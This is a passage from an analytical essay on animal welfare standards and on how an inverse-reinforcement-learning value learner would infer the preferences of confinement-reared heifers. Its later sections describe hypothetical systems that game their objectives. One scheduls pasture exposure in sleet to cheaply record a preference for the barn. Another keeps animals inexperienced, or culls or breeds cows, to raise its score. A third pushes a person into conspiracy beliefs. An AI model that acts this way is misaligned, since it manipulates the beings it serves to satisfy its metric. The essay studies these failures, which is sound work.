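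Dawkins similarly argues that animals may want the result of a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Cows learn to press a button that starts a rotating brush, then stand still while it grooms them. They push heavy gates to reach the brush and choose it over a tree. Wild cows never used such a brush, but it provides the touch that a cow would otherwise get by rubbing on a tree. On a list of cows' needs, "being able to scratch wherever it itches" would therefore be about right, while "rubbing against trees" would be a mistake. "Grazing" needs the same care, since cows may go to pasture partly for a comfortable place to lie.

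Nussbaum can accept nearly all of these examples because she does not propose copying nature. But she still has to say how to evaluate a species' abilities. If an ability matters because animals want to use it or enjoy using it, then the desire or enjoyment is what counts, and an animal's species is only evidence of it, as Browning thinks. If the ability matters for some other reason, Nussbaum has to explain why a horse is worse off without room to move even when having room would not make it feel any better.

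Nussbaum answers that it is a waste and a tragedy when a creature never gets to use a good ability it was born with. This persuades people who already share the intuition but gives others little reason to change their minds. The disagreement seldom affects what a keeper should do, however, because nearly all real horses would feel better with room to move.

Domestication raises a different problem because it changes what a species needs. In an interview with Boston Review, Nussbaum points out that sheep have changed so much that they suffer if nobody shears them, so shearing is now part of a good life for a sheep. Delon mentions dogs. According to the dog researcher Alexandra Horowitz, their brains and senses have changed so much that they could no longer survive outside human civilisation. *Naturalness and animal welfare* (Yeates, 2018) proposes comparing animals affected by people with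 the closest unaffected population. For a sheep or a dog, that population may be too different to be much of a guide.

Fraser and colleagues define an animal's nature as its adaptations, perhaps modified by domestication and by its own experience. Including experience is risky, because an owner could then say that sixteen months in a barn have made a heifer a barn animal. But they also include the type of development that is normal for the species, which a heifer that has never been on grass has not had. Anyone drawing up a list of needs should accept changes made over many generations of breeding more readily than changes made by one animal's housing.

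Individuals also differ, as the Bristol hens did in the pens they chose, and Browning notes that a norm for a whole species leaves out differences in personality. Nussbaum can reduce this problem by treating each entry on her list as an opportunity, so that the barn should have a high perch even if a timid hen never uses it. This works less well for company than for perches, because a hen that dislikes the flock still has to live in it.

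### Hens bred to be blind

Animals can lose wants and abilities through breeding as well as through rearing. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared sighted hens with hens that had hatched blind because of a natural mutation. Between 20 and 28 weeks of age, the blind hens laid more eggs, ate less and had less damage to their feathers and combs. They did not peck out one another's feathers or cannibalize one another, which are serious problems in large flocks. Ali and Cheng suggested that blind hens could be used in egg production.

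Many people find the idea of breeding blind hens repellent, but if welfare is all that matters and blind hens suffer less, breeding them looks like an improvement. John Webster, who helped write the Five Freedoms, a widely used list of welfare requirements, concludes that welfare cannot be all that matters. He thinks we should also respect an animal's telos, its basic biological and psychological nature, or what he calls "the pigness of a pig".

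Sandøe and colleagues defend the view that only welfare matters, understood as how life feels to the animal. They cite two later studies, one of them unpublished, in which blind chickens gathered together less and were less likely to do the same things at the same time. Some walked in circles or pecked at the air, and many bumped into furniture and other birds. In the unpublished study, nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones. Sandøe and colleagues think the 1985 comparison made the blind hens look better off than they were because the sighted hens in it were pecking one another so badly.

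The later studies involved different mutations, which may have had effects besides blindness, and several people worked on both the studies and the defence. Even so, blind chicks had trouble finding feed, which is a fairly obvious disadvantage of blindness.

The pecking figures are the most relevant to what the hens wanted. Sighted adults spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for hens that went blind while growing up and 8.2% for hens blind from hatching. The last group had never seen anything to peck at but still pecked, so breeding had apparently removed much of what makes pecking rewarding without removing the urge. Observing wild relatives would have suggested including foraging in the list of needs, and the blind hens' behaviour supports keeping it there.

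Webster could reply that this is a matter of luck, and that another breeding project might succeed. Sandøe and colleagues answer that an improvement on present conditions is not necessarily the right choice. If farmers could make crowded barns tolerable by breeding blind hens, they would have less reason to develop better barns, so someone who cares only about welfare can oppose the project. They also suggest that our everyday dislike of such projects is a sensible guide, because quick technical fixes to biological problems usually fail. But they think that if blind hens were better off and nobody could find a better solution, objectors would bear the burden of proof.

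They argue that appealing to telos does not meet that burden. A hen that is blind because of her genes has a different nature from a sighted hen, so letting her live blind does not thwart it. Bernard Rollin, the philosopher who made telos prominent in animal ethics, himself sees no moral problem in changing an animal's nature to make it happier, unless the change harms others. Appealing to rights does not meet the burden either. Blinding a sighted hen would take something from her, but a hen blind from conception never had sight to lose, and a sighted chick in her place would have been a different bird.

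This last argument does not apply to rearing. The heifer existed before the barn shaped her tastes, and the same heifer could have grown up on grass, so her keeper can deprive her of something. It is therefore easier to object to suppressing a want through confinement than to removing it through breeding.

Browning's "torpid tiger" is a purer case than the blind hens. A zoo breeds from its quietest tigers until it has animals that sleep all day, never pace and have no interest in hunting. Such a tiger has everything it wants, so by the as-given standard the zoo has no reason to regret breeding it. Exposure would not supply a reason either if the tiger still preferred to sleep after a fair trial of hunting games. Browning says that our unease may be only aesthetic, but the tiger may also be missing pleasures a livelier tiger would have. In that case its welfare is lower than that of a contented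 ordinary tiger, even though nothing frustrates it.

This gives people who judge only by welfare a good objection to some breeding projects. If a zoo could keep either lively, contented tigers or sleepy, only slightly contented ones, it has a reason to choose the lively ones, and nobody has to show that it wronged any particular tiger. The objection holds only if the zoo can keep lively tigers well. If the only alternative is a tiger that paces all day, the sleepy one is probably better off.

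Nussbaum would presumably say that a blind hen has an impoverished life even if she is comfortable, because hens live by sight. But this argument works only if blind hens still count as the same kind of animal as sighted ones. After enough generations, a breeder could claim to have created a new kind of chicken with its own needs, much as the needs of sheep have changed. Delon says that an animal should be able to flourish without changing the kind of creature it is, but this does not settle when a new kind begins. The species-typical standard is therefore better for judging how people house and rear animals than for judging what they breed.

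### When nobody can retest the animal

Sometimes people cannot fairly test whether an animal wants something it has missed. The farm may have no field, the cow may be too lame to walk to it, or an architect may be designing a barn for calves not yet born. Even critics of using natural behaviour as the standard accept it as a guide in these cases. Browning calls it a useful shortcut when people know little about an animal's preferences or experiences, and Dawkins says it provides the most likely candidates for what animals value.

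Some entries on a list of species-typical needs have stronger evidence than others. Several kinds of experiment support giving hens litter, so a keeper can provide it without testing his own flock. The evidence for giving pasture to a cow that has spent five years indoors is weaker, because Motupalli's older cows hardly used it. A farmer who can't test her should start with inexpensive things she can ignore, such as a brush, a softer bed or a small yard, and watch what she does with them. Moving her outside permanently because pasture is on the list would be much riskier.

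The standard can also support provisions whose benefits would not appear in a short preference test. Browning mentions mink that had the chance to play in water and later played more in their cages. A test that recorded only how long the mink spent in the water would not have measured this increase in play.

Some captive animals lack things that no period of exposure could replace. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum proposes judging captivity by whether animals can carry out their characteristic activities in attractive and typical surroundings. She thinks that parrots, many fish and most smaller animals could live in captivity on these terms, but that elephants and whales never could, because they need huge distances and large social groups. Her example is Tilikum, an orca taken from his pod when young, who later killed his trainer. Orcas learn much of their behaviour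 from one another, so he had no chance to learn how orcas live. Nussbaum says the killing should have surprised no one. Confinement alone may have been enough to cause it, so it is hard to know how much the lost learning contributed, but both explanations count against capturing another orca.

The standard is much less useful for deciding what to do with an orca already in a tank. Nussbaum accepts that animals used to captivity may never learn to live in the wild, so releasing a captive orca into the open sea because orcas belong there could kill it. The orca's keepers can still use the list to decide what to improve, starting with space and suitable company, and judge each change by the animal's health and behavior afterwards.

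## What a value learner infers from an animal that has known only confinement

A keeper can use a list of species-typical needs before observing a particular animal, but a value learner that uses reward inference starts with the animal's behaviour. This method can work well on people who know their options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and that recommendations based on them improved route quality by 16–24%. Most of those travellers presumably knew what a hill or a traffic jam was like. A heifer raised in a barn does not know what a field is like, so the same calculation can fit her behaviour perfectly and still badly misjudge her preferences.

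### How reward inference works, step by step

The designer first describes the animal's situation as a set of states, such as lying in the barn, eating at the trough or standing in the field, and lists the actions available in each. The designer also specifies the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The designer leaves out only the rewards, which the learner must infer.

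Next, the designer chooses a family of candidate reward functions. A common choice is a weighted sum of features, such as feed, dry bedding, grass and company. The program tries one set of weights and works out the value of each action, usually written Q:

Q(action) = reward now + discount factor × expected value of what follows

For a heifer at the barn door, the value of setting off includes the effort of the walk and the discounted value of the grazing at the end.

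The program then turns these values into probabilities with a formula called the softmax rule:

P(action) = exp(Q(action)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q/σ) over all available actions

The rule makes better actions more likely without making them certain. If σ is close to zero, the animal almost always takes the best action, and if σ is very large, it chooses nearly at random.

Finally, the program compares its predictions with what the animal did. In a widely used version, it totals how much of each feature the real heifer obtained and how much a heifer with the trial weights would have obtained. If the real heifer spent more time near feed than predicted, the program raises the weight on feed. It repeats this until the totals match.

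Economists derived the same rule by assuming that the animal always takes its best option but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see, such as a noise behind the gate. Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the animal gains something from varying its behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scaling the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions can show which is right.

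A more serious problem is that designers usually assume the animal's expectations match the true odds, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. It may be reasonable for a commuter, but not for a heifer that has never been through the gate.

### Behind a closed gate

If a heifer has never been let out of the barn, the field never appears in the record of her behaviour. A designer could set the reward for grass at −100 or +100 and the value learner would predict the same behaviour inside the barn, so both values would fit the record equally well.

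*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that changing the rewards in states an animal's behaviour has no chance of reaching does not change that behaviour. It also shows that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of recorded sequences. However, this measure of error ignores any change in the weights that would leave behaviour the same. Ten times as much footage of a heifer kept in a barn could therefore cut the squared error in the estimate of how much she likes deep straw to about a tenth, without improving the estimate of how much she likes grass.

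Economists use inferred preferences to predict behaviour in conditions that have not occurred. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what Danish car buyers wanted under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what they would do if the tax fell. This is reasonable because the buyers knew what a car was, and only the prices would change. A heifer raised in confinement does not know what a field is, so a learner cannot rely on such knowledge when predicting how she will respond to her first field.

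A value learner could report every answer that fits the behaviour instead of picking one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set as all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour. For a heifer behind a closed gate, the feasible set includes every possible value of grass. A learner that reported this range would at least show the farmer that he could not answer his question from the footage.

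### What 17.4% outdoors can mean

Opening the gate gives the learner some evidence, because the heifer can now refuse to go out. In the simplest model, she has two options, and the chance that she is outside at any moment is:

P(out) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_out − R_in − c)))

R_out and R_in are the rewards of being outside and inside, and c is the penalty for unfamiliarity, which covers fear and anything else that makes a new place harder to use. We can apply the formula to Motupalli's heifers by treating the share of time they spent outside as the probability of choosing to be outside, and setting σ to 1. The net value of going out, R_out − R_in − c, is then the logarithm of time outside divided by time inside. For the indoor-reared heifers in 2012, it was ln(0.174/0.826), or about −1.56.

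Treating time shares as probabilities assumes that a heifer chooses afresh from moment to moment, but heifers lie down for long periods and follow one another. It also assumes that more time means more value, so a cow that badly wants two hours of grazing a day and no more would get a strongly negative score for pasture.

| Group | Time at pasture | Net value of going out |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor-reared heifers, 2012 | 17.4% | −1.56 |
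| Pasture-reared heifers, 2012 | 44.4% | −0.22 |
| Two seasons on pasture, 2013 | 62.1% | 0.49 |
| Second season only, 2013 | 68.4% | 0.77 |
| No experience of pasture, 2013 | 2.5% | −3.66 |

A learner without c in its model would attribute all of the −1.56 to dislike of pasture and infer that the inexperienced cows of 2013 disliked it far more. More footage would only increase its confidence in this.

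A learner whose model includes c has a different problem, because many combinations of taste and unfamiliarity give the same total. Three of these combinations show how much the explanations can differ.

| Explanation | R_out − R_in | c | Time outside now | Time outside if c falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes pasture | −1.56 | 0 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| She has the same taste as a pasture-reared heifer but is wary | −0.22 | 1.34 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
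| She would be keen on pasture but is very wary | 0.77 | 2.33 | 17.4% | 68.4% |

All three explanations predict the behaviour equally well, so the footage gives the learner no reason to favour one. If the learner initially assigns them equal probability, it will still do so after a year of watching heifers behave this way. If its designer gives it a strong initial belief that cows are wary, or that they are not, it will keep that belief.

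Exposure distinguishes the explanations, which differ in the last column. The indoor-reared heifers' net value rose by 2.33 after part of a summer on grass. The pasture-reared heifers' value also rose by about 0.7, probably because of differences between the years, and subtracting this leaves about 1.6 for exposure. With that increase, the indoor-reared heifers might have spent about half their time outside in the conditions of 2012, so the first explanation looks wrong for most of them.

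The learner still cannot tell whether the 1.6 is lost wariness or a gained liking for grass, because the formula contains only the sum. It therefore cannot tell whether exposure revealed a preference or created one. Watching the change happen does not settle this either, because a falling c and a rising R_out can both produce the same curve. During the ten days of the 2012 test, the indoor-reared heifers went from about 10% outside to about 25%, which raises the net value from −2.2 to −1.1, and either explanation fits that change.

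### What stays hidden in places the animal does use

Even when an animal has experienced every place, a learner cannot fully determine its rewards from its choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour under the softmax rule depends only on differences between the values of actions. Adding 5 to both R_in and R_out therefore does not change the heifer's choice probabilities. A learner cannot tell from her choices whether she likes both places or is miserable in both, which is the objection Duncan raised against preference tests in 1978.

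Rewards can also change in less obvious ways without affecting behaviour. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a learner has found a reward function that fits a heifer who uses both barn and field. A second function adds 9 to her reward when she sets off from the barn to the field, subtracts 1 for each further period she stays there, and subtracts 10 when she sets off home. If she goes out and comes straight back, she gains 9 and loses 10 one period later, which discounting reduces to 9. If she stays one extra period, the discounted changes are +9, −0.9 and −8.1, which also add up to zero. The changes cancel over a trip of any length, so she would behave identically under both functions.

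The two functions make different predictions if the farm changes. Suppose the farmer installs a faulty gate that opens for the animal only half the time. The altered function still adds 9 whenever she sets off, even if she ends up back in the barn, so it predicts that she will keep walking to the gate. The original function predicts far fewer attempts. Rawat and Rust stress this point because people usually infer rewards to predict what will happen in new conditions.

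They also give a reward function that fits any behaviour, the logarithm of the probability of each action. For the indoor-reared heifer, the reward would be −1.75 for being outside and −0.19 for being inside. This function reproduces her behaviour exactly because it only restates it, so a good fit is no evidence that a learner has found what she wants.

The usual remedy is an anchor, an action whose reward the designer claims to know. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so the researchers could set the reward for stopping at zero and measure other rewards against it. A cow has no comparable action. If a designer sets R_in to zero anyway, a heifer in pain on concrete and a heifer comfortable on deep straw both start from zero. The designer therefore needs evidence of pain and illness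 from a source other than the animal's choices.

Watching the animal in more than one environment helps more. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can recover rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments where actions lead to sufficiently different results. A farmer might open a near field one month and a distant one the next. But the proof requires the same rewards in both environments, and an inexperienced heifer may be less afraid, or fonder of grass, in the second month than she was in the first.

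According to Rawat and Rust, work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues in 2021 and by van der Laan and colleagues in 2026 shows that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the animals' observed behavior. A designer can check for this by running the prediction with several of these functions. If they all predict that heifers will use a second water trough, the farmer can probably rely on that prediction. If the predictions differ on whether the heifers will use a field, he needs a different kind of evidence.

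### Modelling what the animal does not know

A learner can do better if its model allows the animal to be mistaken. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers an agent's preferences together with its beliefs, how easily it is tempted and how random its choices are. The agent walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The program considers many possible agents and assigns each a probability based on how likely that agent would be to take the observed path.

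In one example, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop on the map is closed. If the agent thought the shop was open, the best explanation is that it wanted noodles and settled for the café. If it didn't think the shop was open, the route is equally likely whether it loves noodles or hates them. Likewise, a heifer who expects nothing beyond the gate behaves the same way whether or not she would like grass.

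A small calculation shows how beliefs and tastes trade off. Let q be the probability that she gives to finding good grass, G the value of good grass compared with the barn, and −2 the value of bare ground. The net value of going out is then qG − 2(1 − q). Both of the following heifers have a net value of −1.56 and spend 17.4% of their time outside:

- The first gives good grass a 10% chance and would value it at 2.4.
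- The second gives it a 40% chance and would value it at −0.9.

If q were zero, a heifer would spend 11.9% of her time outside whatever the value of G.

This model improves on a single cost c because it predicts how beliefs should change. One good visit would show both heifers that the grass is there. The first should then spend about 92% of her time outside and the second about 29%, so a day or two of grazing could separate them. Motupalli's heifers increased their time outside too slowly for animals that had just discovered something they badly wanted. Fading fear, improving skill at grazing or a growing taste for grass would fit better, though a heifer might also need many visits to learn that the grass is there in all weathers. Cattle may not have anything like a probability in mind, but the model only needs them to behave as though they did.

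Evans and colleagues tested their program by comparing its inferences with people's. In three episodes, an agent ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at the vegetarian café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café and had given in to temptation, and 54% of 50 human participants agreed. People have plenty of experience of temptation and closed restaurants, so their judgement is a fair standard there, but the committee's mistake about chicken wire shows that it would be a poor one for cattle or hens. For animals, the better check is whether the program correctly predicts what they do after exposure.

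*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that when people make yes-or-no decisions that trade one kind of mistake against another, their preferences are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. Almost anyone would decide a clear-cut case the same way. This finding could help with an experienced cow that has learned how often the ground outside is wet, but it offers little help with a heifer that has had no chance to learn what she is weighing up.

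### Pooling animals with different histories

Other animals can supply some of the evidence missing from an inexperienced animal's record. In a hierarchical model, each animal has its own tastes, but the learner assumes that they come from a spread of tastes across the herd. For the two groups in 2012, the model could be:

net value for heifer i = m_i − c × u_i

Here m_i is heifer i's preference for pasture over the barn, and u_i is 1 if pasture is new to her and 0 otherwise. The herd average of m, estimated from the pasture-reared heifers, is about −0.22. Given that average, the gap between the groups implies that c is about 1.3.

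The learner can use these estimates to make a separate prediction for each heifer. An indoor-reared heifer that spends 30% of her time outside has a net value of −0.85. After adding back 1.3, the learner predicts that she will spend about 62% of her time outside once pasture is familiar. For a heifer that spends 5% of her time outside, it predicts about 17%. A hierarchical model would move both predictions partway towards the herd average, because a few days of observation give limited evidence about one animal.

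These predictions assume the same unfamiliarity penalty, c, for every heifer. The heifer at 5% may be unusually fearful rather than unusually fond of the barn, in which case the learner would have underestimated how much she could come to like pasture. Letting c vary between heifers is more realistic, but it brings back the original problem, because the model then has two unknowns for each heifer and only one number from her behaviour. Measuring each heifer's fearfulness separately, for example by how quickly she approaches a strange object in the barn, would help to estimate her c.

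Pooling also assumes that rearing changed c but not tastes. Motupalli divided the calves at random, so the groups should have started with similar tastes on average, but a summer on grass may have given one group a liking that the other never formed. The model would then attribute part of this difference in taste to unfamiliarity. Comparing barn-reared heifers before and after exposure removes any doubt about whether the groups started out alike, but it still requires this assumption.

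*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates what agents share from how they differ. Its method learns what each value means for all the agents, then how much weight each agent gives to it. The paper tests the method only in simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road simulation, values that tended to go together were hard to separate. An animal's preference for pasture is hard to interpret for the same reason, since grass, soft ground, open space and fresh air come together unless somebody offers them separately.

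*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a method that does not require modelling the animal's ignorance. The program trains on behaviour for which the true rewards are known, and learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For cattle, the training examples could pair each heifer's behaviour before exposure with her settled choices afterwards, and the program might learn which kinds of hesitation tend to disappear. It would need far more animals than the dozen in each of Motupalli's groups, and it would learn only about the breeds, ages and barns in its training data. A designer who used the later choices as the right answers would also be adopting the informed-preference standard.

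### Choosing which experience to offer next

A value learner that controls gates and feed can choose the animal's next experience by comparing how much its competing explanations differ in the results they predict. The three explanations for 17.4% all predict the same behaviour at the open gate, so another month of observing it would not help tell them apart. After several weeks on grass, if unfamiliarity had worn off, they would predict 17%, 44% and 68%.

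If the three explanations start out equally likely, the learner needs about 1.58 bits of information to identify the right one. One independent choice after exposure supplies about 0.13 bits on average, so the learner would need at least a dozen such choices and probably many more. Minutes spent lying in the same spot are not independent choices, which is another reason to run the retest for weeks.

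Cheaper experiences can answer part of the question first.

| Next experience | What it could show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another month with the gate open | Very little, unless she starts going out by herself | Delays a better test |
| Fresh-cut grass in the barn | Whether she likes grass as food when the place is familiar | Shows nothing about open ground |
| Her favourite feed in an outdoor yard | How much an unfamiliar place puts her off | Also gives her experience of being outside |
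| Several weeks on pasture | What she chooses once she knows the field | She may miss it if the farm later takes it away |

The favourite feed works as a measuring tool because the learner can find out beforehand how much the animal values it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that used the same logic. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and could then infer what each server believed about the effect of serving in different directions. An observer who knows either the wants or the beliefs can work out the other.

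Suppose a heifer walks to a bucket of concentrate nine times out of ten in a familiar pen, which gives a net value of 2.2, but only half the time in a strange yard, which gives a net value of zero. The strange yard therefore lowers the net value by about 2.2. The learner can use that figure for c when it interprets her behaviour at the pasture gate, as long as the field frightens her about as much as the yard did.

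The learner should begin with experiences that are easy to provide and reverse, even if it learns less from them, because every test may change what the animal wants. The designer therefore has to decide whether the learner may cause such changes, and that decision depends on the learner's goal.

### Reward inference on real animals

Researchers have applied reward inference to real animals, mainly to explain behaviour. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes its use on animals and people in neuroscience and psychology. It highlights recent methods that model behaviour as driven by several goals in turn. These methods are also called hierarchical, but the word refers to the goals within one animal, not to a herd.

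*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) goes further by letting rewards vary over time. Its method breaks behaviour into reusable patterns, then estimates what the animal finds rewarding at each moment. The paper tests the method first in simulations where the true rewards are known, then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. The last step of the method requires a setting that can be divided into distinct states, so the paper shows inferred rewards only for such experiments.

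A model whose rewards vary over time would suit a cow, whose interest in pasture rises at night and falls in the rain. It is risky for an inexperienced animal, because a model that lets rewards change but leaves out fear will treat any change in behaviour as a change in taste. If heifers gradually went out more, it would infer that they were growing to like grass, even if they were only getting over their fear. Before using such a method on a farm, a designer could test it on simulated heifers whose fear fades while their tastes stay fixed, and check whether it wrongly infers a change in taste.

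### What the lack of language costs

With a person, an observer could settle much of this by asking. A woman who never goes to the park can say whether she has ever been there, is frightened of dogs, or finds grass dull. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for robustly aligning one agent's values with another's. He compares the problem to hiring someone to act on your behalf, such as an estate agent. Such arrangements go wrong largely because one side knows things the other doesn't, and more complex information requires richer communication to pass on.

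A value learner running a farm is meant to serve a heifer's preferences, but it does not know what they are. A heifer that calls at the gate or freezes on the track shows something about her present state. But according to LaCroix, no animal communication system studied so far allows signals to be combined into an unlimited number of new messages, as people do with words. A heifer therefore cannot tell anyone that she would go out if there were shade, or if the older cows stayed away from the gate. The learner has to build the shade and see what happens, and it will never test conditions that its designer did not think of.

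We also cannot tell a heifer about a place she has not experienced. Telling the woman that the park has a quiet corner is unlikely to change her tastes, but a heifer can get such information only through experience that may change hers. This is why the learner has so much trouble separating c from R_out.

LaCroix's conclusion is too strong for simple choices. By his own reasoning, the communication needed depends on how complex the missing information is. Whether a heifer prefers a barn or a field is fairly simple, and her behaviour can show it after she has spent a summer in both. Speech can also be a poor guide to preferences, since a woman who has always eaten last may sincerely say that she wants no more. The lack of language matters most when the answer depends on conditions that nobody has tried, or on how the animal's life as a whole seems to it. A learner should remain very uncertain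 about those questions, however much footage it has.

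## Choosing what the value learner should aim at

A value learner could correctly estimate what a heifer wants today and what she would want after a summer on grass, and still have no way to choose which to act on. Its designer has to give it an objective, which is a score to maximize. If a dairy farm installed a system to open gates, place feed, arrange field upkeep and choose how to rear the calves, each of the three standards would give that system a different objective.

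### The three standards as objectives

Under the as-given standard, the system earns points whenever an animal gets what it currently chooses. It would give each cow the bedding she lies on most, notice that one cow avoids the brush the others like, and leave barn-reared heifers indoors with good feed. It would earn no points for finding out what those heifers might have wanted.

Under the informed-preference standard, the system earns points when an animal gets what it would choose after adequate experience. It would take the heifers outside, retest them and act on the result. But it would also control what they experience there. If 40 hours outside count as adequate, the cheapest plan might be to schedule those hours in November sleet, record that the heifers prefer the barn and avoid paying for a field. The designer therefore has to specify the weather, feed and shelter as well as the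 hours.

Under the species-typical standard, the system earns points for each item on a list of needs. It would provide pasture even if no heifer asked for it, but it might also send out a lame cow that finds the walk painful. It could also earn points for useless provisions. For example, a system that counted dust boxes in furnished cages would earn full points for them, though they can stand empty most of the time.

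The objectives also differ in how specific they are. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a 2026 newsletter post from the animal advocacy group Anima International, orders possible targets from broad principles, such as compassion, to specific outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat. The writer is 99.9% confident that an AI should treat sentient beings with compassion, but only 85% confident that it should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness. Compassion is almost certainly a good aim, but it is too general to settle whether a gate controller should let heifers out in the rain. A rule that gives every heifer pasture would settle it, but could be wrong for some heifers. An objective based on what experienced animals choose is between these two in specificity, and people can check it by experiment.

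### How a score for present choices rewards inexperience

In an invented example, the designer scores the system by what each heifer wants at the time. A heifer new to grass rates a month in the barn at 8 and a month in the field at 2, because the field frightens her. One month outside makes her experienced, and from then on she rates the barn at 5 and the field at 10. The system subtracts 3 for each month in the field, which is what the field costs the farm.

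| Heifer | Month in the barn | Month in the field, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| New to grass | 8 | −1 |
| Experienced | 5 | 7 |

An experienced heifer is better off with the field, even after subtracting what it costs the farm (7 with the field, 5 without). But the system scores 8 a month if it never lets her experience grass. If it did, it would score −1 in the first month and at most 7 a month after that. Planning further ahead doesn't change its choice, because 7 a month is still less than 8. On a farm that already grazes its heifers, the same objective would lead the system to close the field before the next calves had experienced it.

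The system could learn to keep heifers from experiencing grass without being programmed to, if its data showed that cattle that have experienced it are harder to satisfy. This is plausible, since mice that lost their enrichment in Latham and Mason's study were worse off than mice that had never had any. The system could also raise its score by selling the cows that wait at the gate or breeding from those that never go near it.

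The incentive disappears if the field's upkeep is low enough and the system plans far enough ahead. If upkeep were 1 a month instead of 3, the system would score 1 in the first month outside and 9 in every later month. Compared with keeping her in, it would lose 7 points in the first month and gain 1 in each month after that, so introducing her to grass would raise its total score only over more than eight months. A system that planned six months ahead would still keep her in.

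A hen, by contrast, seems to want litter before she has ever touched it, so keeping her away from it does not remove the want. A system that counted sham dustbathing as a sign of an unmet want would have a reason to provide litter. The incentive to keep animals inexperienced is therefore strongest for wants that develop only with experience.

### Eight objectives for preferences that a system can change

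Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in people in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function changes with their cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, over any period longer than two steps it gets the highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Yet no plan is best according to both versions of Bob, a situation they call normative ambiguity.

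A barn-reared heifer fits the same model, whether exposure to pasture reveals a want or creates one. She dislikes the field before the change and may like it afterwards. Most people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of introducing the heifer to grass, but the two cases are mathematically the same. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point by changing the story in Bob's example so that the influence seems desirable, while keeping the numbers the same. Any reason to treat the heifer's case differently must come from outside the model. For example, she can go back to the barn whenever she likes, and pasture may well make her healthier.

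Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The table applies these objectives to the invented heifer, assuming the field costs 3 a month. She starts out new to grass on both farms. Without the system, one farm would keep her indoors, and the other would put her on grass from the first month.

| Objective | Whose wants count | Farm that keeps heifers in | Farm that grazes heifers |
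|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The heifer's at the time | Barn | Barn |
| Final reward | The heifer's at the end, applied to every month | Barn | Barn |
| Initial reward | The heifer's at the start | Barn | Barn |
| Myopic reward | The heifer's now, looking only one month ahead | Barn | Barn |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Barn | Field from the second month |
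| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at the time, but the system may not alter how they develop | Barn | Field |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the plan below inaction | Barn | Field |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks, here the experienced heifer's | Field | Field |

The first four objectives keep the heifer indoors on both farms, even though she would be better off outside once she knew the field. Using her initial wants gives the system no direct reason to change them, but it would also keep her in the barn because she started out preferring to be there. Carroll and colleagues show that this objective can lock a person into their initial wants and hold back changes they would have welcomed.

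Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD reproduce whatever the farm already did. They all compare the system with a policy of taking no action. Carroll and colleagues accept that this policy can be hard to define and advise extra caution where it is. It is very hard to define on a farm, because a calf has to be housed somewhere, and keeping a gate shut shapes its preferences as much as opening it. If "no action" means the farm's existing practice, the barn that formed the calf's preferences also becomes the neutral baseline for judging them.

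ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is still useful for choosing a first step. It permits a plan only if the individual would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. The field fails because the inexperienced heifer rates it far below the barn. But an optional yard beside the barn, with her usual feed in both places, might pass, since she would lose nothing by it and an experienced heifer would probably like it. When only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

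Only the privileged reward leads the system to open the gate on both farms, because the designer has already decided that the experienced heifer's wants are the ones that count. The informed-preference standard is an objective of this kind, and so is the species-typical standard, which uses a list of needs instead of an animal's wants. Carroll and colleagues object that someone has to make the moral choice of whose wants count, and that making it does not prevent bad influence. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then dislikes, and keep pushing. Similarly, a system built on the fixed assumption that experienced cows want grass could keep sending out a cow that has come to dislike the field because others bully her there, so her later choices must be able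 to overrule that assumption.

### Moret's proposal to extrapolate what animals want

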